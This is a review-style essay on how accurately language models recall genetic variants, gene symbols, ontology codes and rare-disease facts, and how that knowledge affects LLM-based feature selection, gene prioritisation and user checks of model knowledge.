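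Their examples have the opposite weakness, because a model that suggests variants itself will tend to suggest the ones that appear most often in its training data. rs671, for example, is among the best-documented variants. Success on these variants does not show how the model would handle less-documented rsIDs in a dataset.

| How the test variants are chosen | What the result describes |
|---|---|
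| At random from dbSNP | Behaviour on variants that hardly anyone has discussed |
| By the model | Knowledge of the variants it recalls most easily |
| One famous variant, such as rs671 | Whether a model has learned one very well-documented fact |
| From the columns of a real dataset | What a user of that dataset can expect |

GeneTuring's SNP results are most useful as a test of whether models decline to answer when they lack the information. Low accuracy on random rsIDs is unsurprising, but GPT-4o named a chromosome instead of declining. Even a few correct answers would not show that it recalled any of the variants, because guesses are sometimes right.

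To measure knowledge and abstention together, researchers could group rsIDs into bands by the number of papers that mention them and draw equal numbers from each band. Kandpal and colleagues did this for trivia questions, but neither GeneTuring nor Lee and colleagues did it for variants.

### Named genes and genes with provisional names

Huang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SciHorizon-Gene*, came closer to varying familiarity, though for genes rather than variants. They used public databases to generate over 540,000 questions about more than 190,000 human genes, and tested 27 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on a sample of 2,710. They repeated each multiple-choice question with the correct option in every possible position, so that a model could not gain by favouring the first option. This brought the total to 9,010 prompts per model.

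The researchers used gene names to separate well-studied genes from little-studied ones. The little-studied group had provisional "LOC" symbols, which mark predicted genes without an official symbol. Models were substantially more accurate on genes with ordinary symbols in all three tasks the researchers compared.

This comparison mixes rarity with opacity. Ordinary symbols appear in more papers than LOC numbers, and many also hint at what the gene does, which LOC numbers don't. Huang and colleagues give both explanations but do not separate them. Their data link each gene to its papers in PubMed, so a better test would be to compare LOC genes with ordinary genes that have equally few papers. If the gap remained, opacity would be a likely cause, although LOC genes may also differ in type or in how completely databases describe them.

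The table shows scores out of 100 for some of the models. The overall score averages eight types of question, three of which appear here.

| Model | Synonyms | Chromosome location | Gene Ontology | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.9 | 53.5 | 43.2 | 61.9 |
| GPT-4o | 84.6 | 56.2 | 17.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.6 | 14.0 | 25.4 | 45.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75.0 | 38.1 | 39.2 | 57.0 |
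| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.9 | 47.9 | 34.6 | 59.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.7 | 17.2 | 2.8 | 34.0 |
| BioMistral-7B | 48.8 | 15.8 | 9.8 | 33.6 |

Newer models are not always better at recalling simple facts about genes. GPT-5 had the highest overall score of the 27 models, but it did slightly worse than GPT-4o on synonyms and chromosome locations. Nearly all of its lead over GPT-4o came from questions about Gene Ontology and about which tissues a gene is active in. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored lower than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both synonyms and chromosome locations.

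Extra training on biomedical text did not reliably help either. BioMistral-7B, a version of Mistral-7B trained further on PubMed Central articles, scored about the same overall as the original. Huang and colleagues suggest that these articles contain few of the structured facts that their questions test. Do and colleagues similarly found that a term may appear thousands of times in a model's training data without its code.

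Some questions had several correct answers, such as the synonyms of a gene. On these questions, the models left out correct answers more often than they chose wrong ones. An incomplete list can also mislead a user, even if everything in it is true.

### Questions with no right answer

Huang and colleagues also asked about facts that the databases do not record, such as the synonyms of a gene with none listed. The correct choice was "no right answer", and any other counted as a hallucination. Within a model family, larger and newer models generally made the correct choice more often. Most models did better when the missing fact was a synonym than when it was a chromosome.

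Among the eight models with the best overall scores, GPT-4o resisted hallucination best on these questions, but in GeneTuring it invented symbols for nearly every Ensembl ID. The two sets of questions differ in several ways, but one likely cause is that the multiple-choice format gives the model an option to decline. ChatGPT gave more wrong answers when Sun and colleagues removed the "unsure" option from their prompt. A good score on questions that include such an option therefore does not show that a model would abstain when a user simply asks for a fact.

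"No right answer" also means something different from "I don't know". A gene with no chromosome listed in the database still lies somewhere in the genome, so "No right answer" is correct because the record has a gap. A model could choose it because it knows about this gap or because it does not recognise the gene. A model that always chose it would score perfectly on these questions, so the result is only informative alongside accuracy on questions that do have an answer.

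### Supplying abstracts

SciHorizon-Gene also compared answers with and without PubMed abstracts about the gene in the prompt. The abstracts did not consistently improve the answers. When models had to list a gene's Gene Ontology terms, precision was about the same with the abstracts, but recall was lower and the hallucination rate was higher.

The scoring explains part of this. The researchers matched the models' descriptions to official Gene Ontology terms and counted any description without a match as hallucinated. A true phrase taken from an abstract could therefore count as a hallucination if the ontology words the idea differently.

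Something similar happened when models summarised what a gene does. The researchers scored each summary partly by its similarity to a short reference text from NCBI. For the gene SHOC2, the length of GPT-4o's summary grew from 51 to 137 when it had the abstracts, and its word-overlap score fell from 0.225 to 0.185. The added details, such as the protein's role in growth-factor signalling, came from the abstracts and lowered the score because the reference text left them out.

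These results are consistent with SeqSnap's success with SNPs, because supplying text helps most when the text contains the requested answer in the requested form. A dbSNP record lists the chromosome in a fixed field, so the model only has to copy it. When the text is an abstract describing an experiment, the model has to work out which official terms would apply to the gene.

### Rare diseases

Orphanet is a large catalogue of diseases that few patients have but that researchers describe in words. *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* (2025) tested six models on 10,892 of these diseases. The researchers asked each model for each disease's main symptoms and the genes that cause it. They matched the answers to official gene symbols and HPO terms, and compared these with expert-made lists.

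GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 recalled over 60% of the listed gene associations. Recall of symptoms was weaker, and overall recall across the six models was generally low. The gene result is still far above GPT-4's 8% success rate at supplying HPO codes in Do and colleagues' test. The tasks differ, but the comparison fits the view that models can recall many facts about a rare disease without being able to recall the codes that databases use for it.

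The researchers also tried the models' symptom lists in LIRICAL, a program that ranks possible diseases by how well they fit a patient's symptoms. Across 8,000 patient records, these lists gave rankings close to those from expert-made lists. Although the models often failed to recall the exact terms, the rankings could still be close because many of the models' terms were similar in meaning to the correct ones. For example, "poor coordination" can still point to the right disease when the expert list has a more specific term.

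Several models also agreed on symptoms that were missing from the expert lists. The researchers see these as hypotheses. However, models trained on much of the same text can share errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that a symptom is real.

### Correct names with invalid codes

In *From knowledge generation to knowledge verification*, Hamed, Crimi and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to produce thousands of pairs linking a disease to a drug, a symptom or a gene, with an ontology code for each term. They then looked up the names in the relevant ontologies.

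| Type of name | Share found in the ontology |
|---|---|
| Diseases paired with drugs | 98% |
| Drugs | 91% |
| Genes or proteins | 80% |
| Biological processes | 96% |
| Symptoms | 61% |

The low figure for symptoms mostly reflects everyday wording, such as "sad mood" for depression, but the researchers report that the codes were often invalid or redundant.

In the preprint's sample output, ChatGPT gave hypertension the code DOID:9351, which is a real code but stands for diabetes mellitus. Hamed and colleagues list the correct code as DOID:10763. In the same sample, ChatGPT gave the correct codes for asthma and breast cancer, which are both very common diseases.

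For symptoms, ChatGPT counted upwards, giving SYMPTOM:1001 for headache, SYMPTOM:1002 for frequent urination and SYMPTOM:1003 for shortness of breath. The prompt may have encouraged this. Its one example gave nosebleed the code SYMPTOM:1080, but codes in the Symptom Ontology begin with "SYMP:" and have seven digits. The model copied the format of the example, so these errors are weak evidence of what it would have produced with a correct one.

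The high scores for names do not show that the pairs were true. The sample matches breast cancer with carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, and asthma with zidovudine, an HIV drug. All four names are real, so they would pass the name check. Hamed and colleagues tested the pairs separately and found 90% of the disease–drug pairs in abstracts from 2020 to 2024. But a pair passed if both names appeared in the same abstract, even one that did not connect them, so passing does not show that the drug treats the disease.

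### A study that found almost no fabrication

In *Gene Set Summarization Using Large Language Models*, Joachimiak, Caufield and colleagues (2024) gave models lists of 3 to 200 human genes and asked what the genes had in common. Biologists often need such summaries after an experiment identifies a group of active genes. In one version of the test, the prompt contained only gene symbols, so the model had to rely on its memory. In two others, the prompt also contained descriptions of the genes.

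The researchers then examined every term from GPT-3.5 that the Gene Ontology did not link to the genes in question. They found no true hallucinations. Some terms were obsolete, and others described a closely related function. For example, GPT-3.5 suggested glucose transport where the official record listed the transport of glucose-6-phosphate, a compound made from glucose.

Several features of the test made fabrication less likely or harder to detect. Gene symbols are often readable and widely used, and a list of genes has many acceptable descriptions. A term passed if it described any one gene in the set, so a broad term such as "cell signalling" would nearly always pass for a set of 200 genes. The models rarely found the most precise and informative term from the standard statistical analysis, so their answers could be true but not very useful.

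The prompt also avoided asking for ontology codes, because the researchers had seen GPT models invent plausible ones. In the same experiments, some summaries included p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if only chance were at work, although the models had not run any statistical test. The models also invented p-values when the researchers asked for them. GPT-3.5 could therefore describe the genes reasonably well while making up the numbers that would make the description look reliable.

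The answers were also unstable. The researchers ran each prompt twice, changing only the end marker from three hash signs to three equals signs, and the two lists shared few terms. Even if every term in a list was reasonable, a user who saw only that list would not know how many others the model could have given.

### Tumour variants and newer models

In cancer genetics, the strength of the evidence on a variant is a rough guide to how well known it is. CIViC, a public database of variants that affect how tumours respond to treatment, grades the evidence for each entry from A, the strongest, downwards. *From Mutation to Medication* (2026) tested whether models take account of variants that make a tumour resist a drug. For entries with grade A evidence, models distinguished resistance well, with scores of +71 to +100. In eight of the nine models in the main comparison, scores fell steadily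 as the evidence weakened.

Variants with strong evidence probably appear in more papers and guidelines, so familiarity could explain the pattern. But weaker evidence also makes the correct answer less certain. A model could disagree with a CIViC entry because the variant was missing from its training data or because the studies conflict, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

The researchers added GPT-5 in October 2026. It distinguished resistance better than the GPT-4 models, but it strongly recommended a drug that the tumour would resist, without qualification, in 11.9% of cases, compared with 8.0% for GPT-4.1 and 5.8% for GPT-4o. A model can therefore be more accurate on average and still state its errors with more confidence.

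*An auditable agentic pipeline for variant-to-gene prioritisation, validated against orthogonal functional evidence* (2026) tested a still newer model, GPT-5.2, on choosing the gene most likely to explain a link between a region of the genome and a trait. GPT-5.2 chose correctly in 137 of 182 regions where the pipeline had produced the list of candidates by itself, but in only 7 of the 114 regions where the researchers had to add the correct gene to the list. Because the model was choosing among named genes, these results don't show how often it would invent a gene when given only an rsID.

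None of these studies repeats GeneTuring's SNP questions on a model released in 2026. Newer models may recall more variants, decline to answer more often or look up the record without being told to. The 99% error rate was measured for GPT-4o on random Ensembl IDs in 2024, so it is not a reliable estimate for current models.

### Billing codes and article citations

Hospitals in many countries use versions of ICD-10 for billing. The closest evidence is Bombieri and colleagues' test, in which GPT-4 gave the right code for 37.5% of labels in the international version. The US version for diagnoses is several times larger, with more than 70,000 codes, many for very specific situations. A model would probably do worse on a random sample of those codes, though it could do better on the common diagnoses that make up most bills.

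Citations resemble coded records in that a reader can check whether the article exists. Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026) propose using the accuracy of references as a general measure of how much misinformation a chatbot produces. They asked three versions of ChatGPT and three of Gemini for references on 25 topics in ear, nose and throat medicine. All the topics are highly cited, so the study cannot show how errors change with familiarity. Naboulsi's experiment on fake citations included well-known, little-cited and non-existent works, and a breakdown by these groups would be closer to the comparison GeneTuring lacks for variants.

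A citation is also more readable than an rsID. A model trained on text from a research field can produce a plausible author, journal and title, and some of these may be right even when the article does not exist. It cannot work out an article's PubMed number in the same way. Asking a model for both the title and the PubMed number of the same articles would show how much its success with citations depends on readable names.

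## When can a prediction rest on what a model remembers about its inputs?

Choosing the inputs for a prediction is hard when a table has thousands of columns but only a few dozen rows, because a statistical method will find many columns that match the outcome by luck. A language model can help by recalling which columns matter, but only if it has learned what their names stand for and if what it learned holds in this table.

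### Choosing columns by their names

In the simplest version of the method, the researcher gives the model one column name and the outcome, such as "blood pressure" and "heart failure", and the model returns an importance score between 0 and 1. The researcher keeps the highest-scoring columns and trains an ordinary statistical model on them. *LLM-Select* (Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar, 2024) compared this version with two others. In one, the model ranks all the names in a single answer. In the other, it picks one column at a time, and after each pick the researcher tells it how well the chosen columns predict the outcome, so this version does use the data to choose columns.

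The experiments used 14 small datasets with roughly 10 to 70 columns each and seven large ones with about 3,000. The columns GPT-4 chose from their names generally predicted about as well as those that lasso and similar methods chose from the data. Four of the small datasets came out after the models' training cutoff, so the models could not have memorised analyses of them. Results from the smaller Llama 2 models were less consistent.

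The method needs names that describe the columns. It also assumes that what people have written about a subject holds in the dataset, which may not be true if, for example, a hospital treats unusual patients. To test the first requirement, Jeong and colleagues replaced the column names with labels such as "feature_1". The columns GPT-4 chose then did worse than randomly chosen ones on 11 of the 14 small datasets. On a set of credit records, GPT-4's AUROC, summarized across selections of different sizes, fell from 0.80 to 0.57, while random selection scored 0.70.

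An rsID gives a model that has not learned it no more information than "feature_1" would. But an rsID looks like something a model could have facts about, while "feature_1" is obviously a placeholder.

Memar, Wang and Agah (2026), in *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, measured how much column names help a model choose columns when the number chosen is fixed. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, summary statistics for each column under its real name, an anonymous name or a name shuffled from another column. On three datasets with a numerical outcome, real names raised R², the share of variation that the prediction explains, by 0.20 over anonymous names and 0.16 over shuffled names. On three datasets with a categorical outcome, real names raised AUROC by less than 0.02.

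Classical methods generally predicted better than the small models. Across the category datasets, lasso's mean AUROC was 0.91 and Qwen's was 0.82. The classical methods had access to the test rows when choosing columns, which gave them an advantage, but they generally still predicted better in a control without it. The larger Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.88, though it kept twice the share of columns that Qwen did.

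### How FREEFORM works

Lee and colleagues applied the method to genetic variants. Their system, FREEFORM, uses GPT-4o to choose 15 variants and then propose ways of combining them.

1. The model answers yes or no to whether each variant is relevant to the task. The researchers adjust the wording, for example to "potentially relevant", according to how many variants pass.
2. A program splits the remaining variants at random into buckets of about 50 to 100, and the model picks the 15 most relevant from each. It picks 15 every time in case all the useful variants are in one bucket.
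3. The model's picks depend on the order of the list, so the program shuffles each bucket, repeats the question and keeps the variants with the most votes. It merges the winners and repeats the process until 15 are left. In the final round, the model reasons step by step and votes ten times.
4. The model receives the 15 names and data on up to 16 people, including their known outcomes. It proposes new columns that combine variants, such as the product of two of them, and GPT-3.5 turns the proposals into code.
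5. The program repeats step 4 to get 20 sets of columns, trains a classifier on each and averages their probabilities.

The first three steps use no data on individual people. Lee and colleagues also tried repeatedly prompting the model for the single most relevant variant. Towards the end, it often failed to name a valid variant and tended to repeat earlier choices. They attribute this to the choice becoming more ambiguous as the obvious variants run out, but it would also happen if the model had run out of variants it could recall.

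They tested FREEFORM on two public datasets. In the table, a range covers two standard classifiers, logistic regression and random forest.

| | Ancestry | Hereditary hearing loss |
|---|---|---|
| People in the dataset | 2,403 | 1,209 |
| Variants | 8,688 | 144 |
| Column names | rsIDs | HGVS names |
| Outcome | One of five populations | Affected (76%) or not (24%) |
| People used for training | 20 | 16 |
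| AUROC with GPT-4o's 15 variants | 0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| AUROC with GPT-3.5's 15 variants | 0.77–0.79 | 0.52–0.54 |
| AUROC after adding GPT-4o's combinations | 0.95–0.96 | 0.51–0.54 |

On ancestry, lasso needed 80 people to match FREEFORM with 10. Most of the benefit came from choosing the right variants. GPT-4o chose much better variants than GPT-3.5, but the two models' combinations gave almost the same AUROC (0.957 and 0.955 with logistic regression). On hearing loss, the predictions were barely better than chance.

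### Why the hearing-loss predictions failed

Lee and colleagues think the models had learned about few of the hearing-loss variants. But the dataset differs from the ancestry data in several other ways that could produce the same result.

The variants themselves predict hearing loss only moderately well. In *Large language models streamline automated machine learning for clinical studies* (Tayebi Arasteh, Han and colleagues, 2024), classifiers trained on all 1,209 people reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77 on 569 others, even with about 75 times as much training data as FREEFORM had.

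One reason is that the 144 variants lie in only three genes. *Molecular diagnose of a large hearing loss population from China* describes a search of 227 hearing-loss genes in 1,027 patients. The search found a cause in these three genes for 503 patients. For the other half, the columns of a dataset like this one would hold no known cause. In two of the three genes, GJB2 and SLC26A4, hearing loss usually occurs only when both copies are faulty, so some people with normal hearing also carry the variants.

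A weak signal limits how good the predictions can get, but it does not explain why FREEFORM scored 0.54 instead of 0.77. The 0.77 is only a rough upper limit. *Data for: Machine learning-based genetic diagnosis models* (Luo, 2021) reports that one of the study's two sets of people came from medical records and the other from the Disabled Persons' Federation. The larger studies therefore probably tested their classifiers on a different kind of group from the one they trained on, which FREEFORM did not have to do.

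The small training sample probably explains much of the gap. If 5% of people carry a variant, there is a 44% chance that nobody in a sample of 16 carries it. If nobody does, the classifier cannot learn what the variant does, even if GPT-4o was right to choose it. Ancestry is easier to learn from a few people because some variants are very common in one population and rare in the others.

Class imbalance matters mainly because it makes the sample effectively even smaller. With a 76–24 split, a sample of 16 contains only about four unaffected people. AUROC does not directly depend on the proportion of people affected, and the classifiers trained on all 1,209 people had the same split.

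Two of Lee and colleagues' results could support their explanation, but neither is decisive. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did equally badly at choosing hearing-loss variants, which the researchers read as a sign that both models lacked the knowledge. The two models would also score the same if 16 people were too few for a better choice of variants to make a difference. Adding each variant's gene to the prompt did not help either, but the dataset has only three genes, so a gene's name gives little information about any one variant.

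The three genes are also among the most studied in hearing loss. One GJB2 variant, c.235delC, is a leading cause of inherited deafness in East Asia and the subject of many papers. GPT-4o probably knows at least some of the important variants, so a weak signal and a tiny sample seem more likely to be the main causes, although gaps in the model's knowledge may have contributed.

Researchers could check this by using all 1,209 people to find the 15 most predictive variants, then training a classifier on those variants using data from only 16 people. If its AUROC were also near 0.54, better knowledge of the variants would not have made the prediction accurate.

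### The SNPs that went back into the ancestry data

The ancestry result has a different weakness. The dataset was limited to SNPs that the GRAF software uses to infer ancestry, which left out some well-known variants. Lee and colleagues took 15 SNPs that GPT-4o had suggested, found them in the original data, and put them back. FREEFORM then chose most of these 15, while the data-driven methods missed many of them. The researchers report that the restored SNPs accounted for much of FREEFORM's advantage.

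The model therefore chose from a list that contained its own earlier suggestions. With data from 20 people, a classifier that used only the 15 suggested SNPs predicted ancestry with an AUROC of 0.94, so the suggestions reflected real knowledge. The data-driven methods could also have chosen these columns. But the result does not show how well FREEFORM would have done on the original curated dataset, which is closer to the ordinary table a user would have.

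The 0.94 should also be compared with a stronger baseline than the 15 SNPs chosen by principal component analysis (PCA), which scored 0.78. PCA finds the main pattern of variation without using the known ancestries, so its top SNPs may all separate the same two or three populations. Many of the columns were ancestry markers, so even 15 chosen at random might have scored fairly well, but Lee and colleagues did not list random selection among their baselines.

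They also write that hallucination can be more likely with variants than with the data in earlier studies. They cite Kandpal and colleagues, who tested trivia questions about named entities and did not separate fabrications from abstentions. The claim is plausible, but GeneTuring's results on random rsIDs are more direct evidence for it.

### How guesses enter a selection

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 variants, 20 of which help predict the outcome. The model has information about 5 of these 20 and none about the other 995. The prompt asks for 15, so the model returns those 5 and picks 10 more at random.

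Of the 995 unknown variants, 15 are informative. The ten guesses therefore add 10 × 15/995, or about 0.15 informative variants on average, for a total of 5.15. In 86% of cases, none of the ten guesses is informative. If the model knows k of the informative variants, the expected total is

k + (15 − k)(20 − k)/(1,000 − k)

| Informative variants the model knows | Expected informative variants among the 15 | Expected useless variants |
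|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 14.70 |
| 1 | 1.27 | 13.73 |
| 5 | 5.15 | 9.85 |
| 10 | 10.05 | 4.95 |
| 15 | 15.00 | 0 |

A model that knows 5 informative variants does about 17 times better than random selection, but nearly all of that gain comes from the third of the list that it knows. If the prompt let the model stop after those variants, the selection would lose almost 10 useless variants and only 0.15 informative ones on average.

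The effect on accuracy may be modest, because a good classifier gives little weight to useless columns. But with only 20 people to learn from, some of the ten guesses will match the outcome by chance. The damage is greater when a researcher treats the list as a finding. GPT-4o can write an equally fluent reason for each of the 15 variants, and the wording may not show which five reasons are based on facts the model learned in training.

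The explanations models give for their scores can be unreliable, as examples from Jeong and colleagues show. For a diabetes dataset, the Llama 2 models described their importance scores as Shapley values, a statistical measure that requires data the models did not have. GPT-3.5 gave one column a score of 0.6. When asked for the calculation, it added 0.2 to a starting score of 0.5 to get 0.7, then "normalised" the result to 0.6.

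Repeated voting, as in FREEFORM, can remove guesses that change between runs. However, the procedure still has to fill 15 places, and a guess the model makes consistently will get votes just as a remembered fact does. The example also assumes that wrong choices are random, but a model that falsely associates a code with the outcome might rank that code above the variants it knows.

### Finding the gene behind a trait

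Most research of this kind uses genes instead of variants, and models recall gene symbols much better than rsIDs. One application follows a genome-wide association study (GWAS), which compares the DNA of many individuals to find regions linked to a trait. A region often contains several genes, so researchers must then work out which one is responsible. GPT-5.2 was given this task for regions of the human genome in the test described earlier.

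Tu, Saab and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic Diagnosis and Discovery Enabled by Large Language Models*, tried the same task with mouse genes. For each of six traits, they gave Med-PaLM 2, a medical language model from Google, a list of candidate genes, and it picked the gene that experiments had confirmed. But researchers had already studied these traits, so the model's training data may have included some of the answers.

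Their second test led to a new finding. A mouse strain called NOD/LtJ goes deaf within weeks of birth, and a known deafness variant does not fully explain why. The researchers compared its genome with those of ten strains that hear normally and found 14 genes with potentially damaging variants unique to NOD/LtJ. Med-PaLM 2 chose Crym. When the researchers repeated the question 100 times with the genes in random order, Crym was among the top five in 98 runs, against about 36 expected by chance. They then repaired the gene in NOD/LtJ mice, which significantly improved their hearing of low-pitched sounds.

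The finding rests on published knowledge about the gene. Earlier studies had shown that Crym is active in the inner ear and that mutations in the human version cause inherited deafness. The model applied this knowledge to a strain where nobody had made the connection. The model would have had much less basis for choosing a gene that no paper linked to hearing.

The prompt also named the genes. The damaging variant in Crym has its own code, rs216145143, and the model would probably have had no useful information from that code alone. The team later studied human patients using a system based on Gemini 2.5 Pro that retrieves research papers, so those results do not show what a model can do from memory alone.

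### Ranking genes for patients with rare diseases

Doctors who suspect a genetic disease can use a patient's symptoms to decide which genes to examine first. In *Assessing the utility of large language models for phenotype-driven gene prioritization*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked models to name likely genes from the symptoms alone, without a list of candidates. Their main dataset covered 276 patients with known diagnoses involving 165 genes. On average, GPT-4 included the right gene among 50 suggestions in 17.0% of cases. For one group of patients from published case reports, GPT-4 included it in 29.5% of cases, compared with 55.3% for Phen2Gene, a specialised program that uses curated databases.

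The models strongly favoured well-known genes. Across the experiments, GPT-4 included FOXG1 in 29% of its 50-gene lists, although it was not the correct gene for any patient. With the most detailed prompt, GPT-4 never named 88 of the 165 correct genes. It also never named TAF1, the correct gene for all 14 patients in one dataset.

Kim and colleagues compared these results with the number of Google Scholar hits for each gene. BRCA1, TP53 and PTEN each had more than 400,000 hits, and the models named them more readily than genes such as TAF1, which had about 10,000. There were exceptions, such as CDKL5, which some models predicted accurately even though it had fewer hits than TAF1.

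Some preference for well-known genes is reasonable, because researchers often study genes that cause many cases. But BRCA1 and TP53 owe much of their fame to cancer research, so their fame is a poor guide to how often they cause a child's developmental disorder. The preference also makes the model least useful for patients whose disorders are caused by little-known genes. They need the most help, since a specialist is likely to think of the famous genes anyway.

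*The application of Large Language Models to the phenotype-based prioritization* (Kafkas, Abdelhakim and colleagues, 2025) made the task easier by giving the model lists of genes, each containing the right gene and between 4 and 99 randomly chosen ones. It compared GPT-4 with Exomiser, a standard program for ranking genes, on two databases of disease-causing variants: ClinVar, which is international, and PAVS, which covers Saudi patients. The table shows how often each method ranked the right gene first.

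| Genes in the list | GPT-4, ClinVar | Exomiser, ClinVar | GPT-4, PAVS | Exomiser, PAVS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% | 89% | 94.8% | 97.6% |
| 25 | 85% | 84% | 77.8% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 87% | 84% | 68.4% | 57.2% |
| 75 | 74% | 82% | 61.8% | 51.6% |
| 100 | 70% | 82% | 57.8% | 58.6% |

GPT-4 did far better here than in Kim and colleagues' test, probably in part because recognising a gene in a list is easier than recalling it from thousands. The random genes also help, because most human genes have no known link to any inherited disease. A model that favoured well-studied genes would often be right even if it did not use the symptoms. Ranking the genes by number of papers would be a useful baseline for showing how much of GPT-4's success came from matching genes to symptoms.

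Exomiser had its own advantage on ClinVar, because the symptoms came from the database it uses to rank genes. PAVS is the fairer comparison because it records symptoms seen in actual patients, and GPT-4 led there for lists of 25 to 75 genes.

The researchers also applied GPT-4 to 32 families who came to a hospital in Riyadh with an undiagnosed disease. Experts judged at least one of GPT-4's top five genes to be a plausible cause in 16 families, compared with 11 for Exomiser. The cause is now known in five families, and GPT-4 had ranked the right gene in its top five for all of them, while Exomiser had done so for two. Five cases are too few to show how large the difference is, but the other candidates in this test came from real genomes instead of a random draw.

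### Missing genes and borrowed facts

When GPT-4 was given a list of genes to rank, it left out at least one gene in 14% to 42% of its answers and added at least one that was not on the list in 1% to 4%, depending on the dataset and prompt. A program can detect both errors by comparing the answer with the list. Without this check, an omission can do harm, because the missing gene may be the cause of the disease.

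False explanations are harder to catch. GPT-4 described a "TOR3A syndrome" that Kafkas and colleagues could not find in the literature, although the similarly named gene TOR1A does cause a movement disorder. It also proposed MYH4 for a patient with deafness, apparently because MYH14 is a known deafness gene. Kim and colleagues saw a related error when GPT-3.5 listed a series of genes from OPA1, which is real, to OPA50, inventing some of the symbols.

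These errors show a drawback of readable names. A symbol such as TOR3A indicates which family the gene belongs to, and the model can then mistakenly link the gene to a disease associated with another member of that family.

### Cases newer than the training data

A model may do well on old cases because the published diagnosis was in its training data, so both teams also tested newer ones. Kafkas and colleagues' ClinVar variants all entered the database between July and October 2023, after GPT-4's training data ended in April. Kim and colleagues collected 130 case reports published after 2023. The models were more accurate on these than on the older cases, and their ten suggestions included the right gene 44% of the time.

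These tests make it unlikely that the models had simply memorised the patients, but they do not show that the models can identify a newly discovered disease gene. Kim and colleagues found their new cases by searching for genes from their older dataset, so the link between gene and disease was already in the literature. They suggest that searching by gene name also favoured highly cited genes, which could explain the higher accuracy. The ClinVar variants were new too, but each belonged to a disease that already had an entry in OMIM, a catalogue of inherited diseases. GPT-4 was given only the gene and the symptoms, and it could have learned the link between them long before the variant appeared.

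A stricter test would use only genes whose first link to a disease appeared after the cutoff. A model could still succeed by reasoning from a gene's function, but not by remembering the answer.

### Choosing biomarkers

*Benchmarking large language models for cell-free RNA diagnostic biomarker discovery* (Gaudio, Bliss and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how the amount of published knowledge affects a model's selection. The researchers asked six models to choose genes whose RNA in the blood could distinguish two groups of people, then trained classifiers on 100 of the chosen genes. They compared these classifiers with others that used random genes or genes whose activity differed between the groups in the data.

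| Groups to distinguish | Published knowledge | Result with the models' genes |
|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis and other respiratory illness | Abundant | About as good as data-driven selection, sometimes better |
| Kawasaki disease and a similar illness that follows COVID-19 in children | Intermediate | Better than random, worse than data-driven selection |
| Chronic fatigue syndrome and inactive people without it | Sparse | Slightly better than random, worse than data-driven selection |

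Chronic fatigue syndrome was hard for every method. In a related test, a standard classifier built from the data was right only 58% of the time, so a weak signal explains part of the poor result. But genes selected from the data still beat the models' choices, which shows that the data contained some useful information the models had not recalled. The hearing-loss experiment could not show this, because its data-driven methods had only the same few people to learn from.

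The models also relied on familiar genes. For each of the three leading models, five or six of the 20 genes it chose most often were the same in all three comparisons. These always included IL1B, IL6 and TNF, which are well known for their role in inflammation. Because these genes are reasonable choices for many illnesses, they may be of little help in distinguishing one inflammatory illness from another.

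Gaudio and colleagues then gave models the RNA measurements and asked them to build the whole classifier. Half the prompts named the disease and encouraged the model to use what it knew, while the other half left out all medical information. Naming the disease did not improve accuracy in any of the three comparisons, so medical knowledge added nothing measurable once the model had data on well over a hundred people. For Kawasaki disease, OpenAI's o3 model was right 84.7% of the time when the prompt named the disease and 84.8% when it did not.

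FREEFORM's advantage also shrank as the number of people in the training data grew, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that samples as small as theirs are rare in practice. Studies of rare diseases often do have very small samples, and a model's memory could in principle help most there. But there are often few papers about a disease with few patients, so the model may have little to remember.

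## How can a user test whether the model knows the identifiers in a dataset?

A user can ask the model about a sample of the identifiers, include some fake ones, hide or shuffle the names, and look at how confident and consistent the answers are. None of these checks needs access to the model's weights or training data. The checks should use the same model version and settings as the prediction. If the prediction will run without web access, the checks should too, because a model that can search may look up what it can't recall.

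### Facts with known answers

dbSNP lists the position and letters of every variant with an rsID, so a short program can mark a model's answers about them. The gene is usually the best thing to ask for, because a guess is rarely right. By contrast, a model that always gives the two letters as A and G will be right for about a third of single-letter variants, because some changes are much more common than others. Many variants lie between genes, so the user should leave those out or accept "none" as correct. The program should also follow merged rsIDs to their current record, and count wrong answers and abstentions separately.

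Suppose the model gets 20 out of 100 answers wrong. The best estimate of its error rate on the whole dataset is 20%, but another sample might have given 15% or 26%. The Wilson score interval, a standard range for a proportion, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of wrong answers, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 20 errors in 100 questions, the interval runs from 13% to 29%. Even a perfect score on 100 questions is compatible with an error rate of almost 4%. Narrowing the interval takes many more questions. *Quantifying Hallucinations in Large Language Models on Medical Textbooks* (Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2026) used the same method on 5,543 medical questions and reported a hallucination rate of 19.7%, with an interval from 18.6% to 20.7%.

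A single rate also hides how the model's results differ between famous and obscure variants. The user can look up how many papers mention each variant, for example in LitVar, group the variants by that count, and sample the same number from each group. The table shows a hypothetical result for a dataset of 10,000 variants and a model that always names a gene.

| Papers that mention the variant | Variants in the dataset | Wrong answers out of 25 | 95% interval |
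|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,000 | 23 | 75–98% |
| 1 to 9 | 2,000 | 17 | 48–83% |
| 10 to 99 | 800 | 8 | 17–52% |
| 100 or more | 200 | 1 | 1–20% |

The model got 49 of the 100 questions wrong, but its error rate on the dataset is much higher because the sample overrepresents famous variants. Weighting each band by its share of the dataset gives 0.7 × 92% + 0.2 × 68% + 0.08 × 32% + 0.02 × 4%, or about 81%, give or take 8 points. The intervals for single bands are wide, so a user who plans to trust the model only on famous variants should ask more questions about those.

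This quiz can overstate or understate what the model knows. A model may name the right gene for a variant and still link the variant to the wrong disease, so it helps to add questions about the variant's published links to the outcome of interest. Jiang and colleagues found that a model may also fail under one wording and succeed under another, so a second wording is worth trying before concluding that the model doesn't know the variant.

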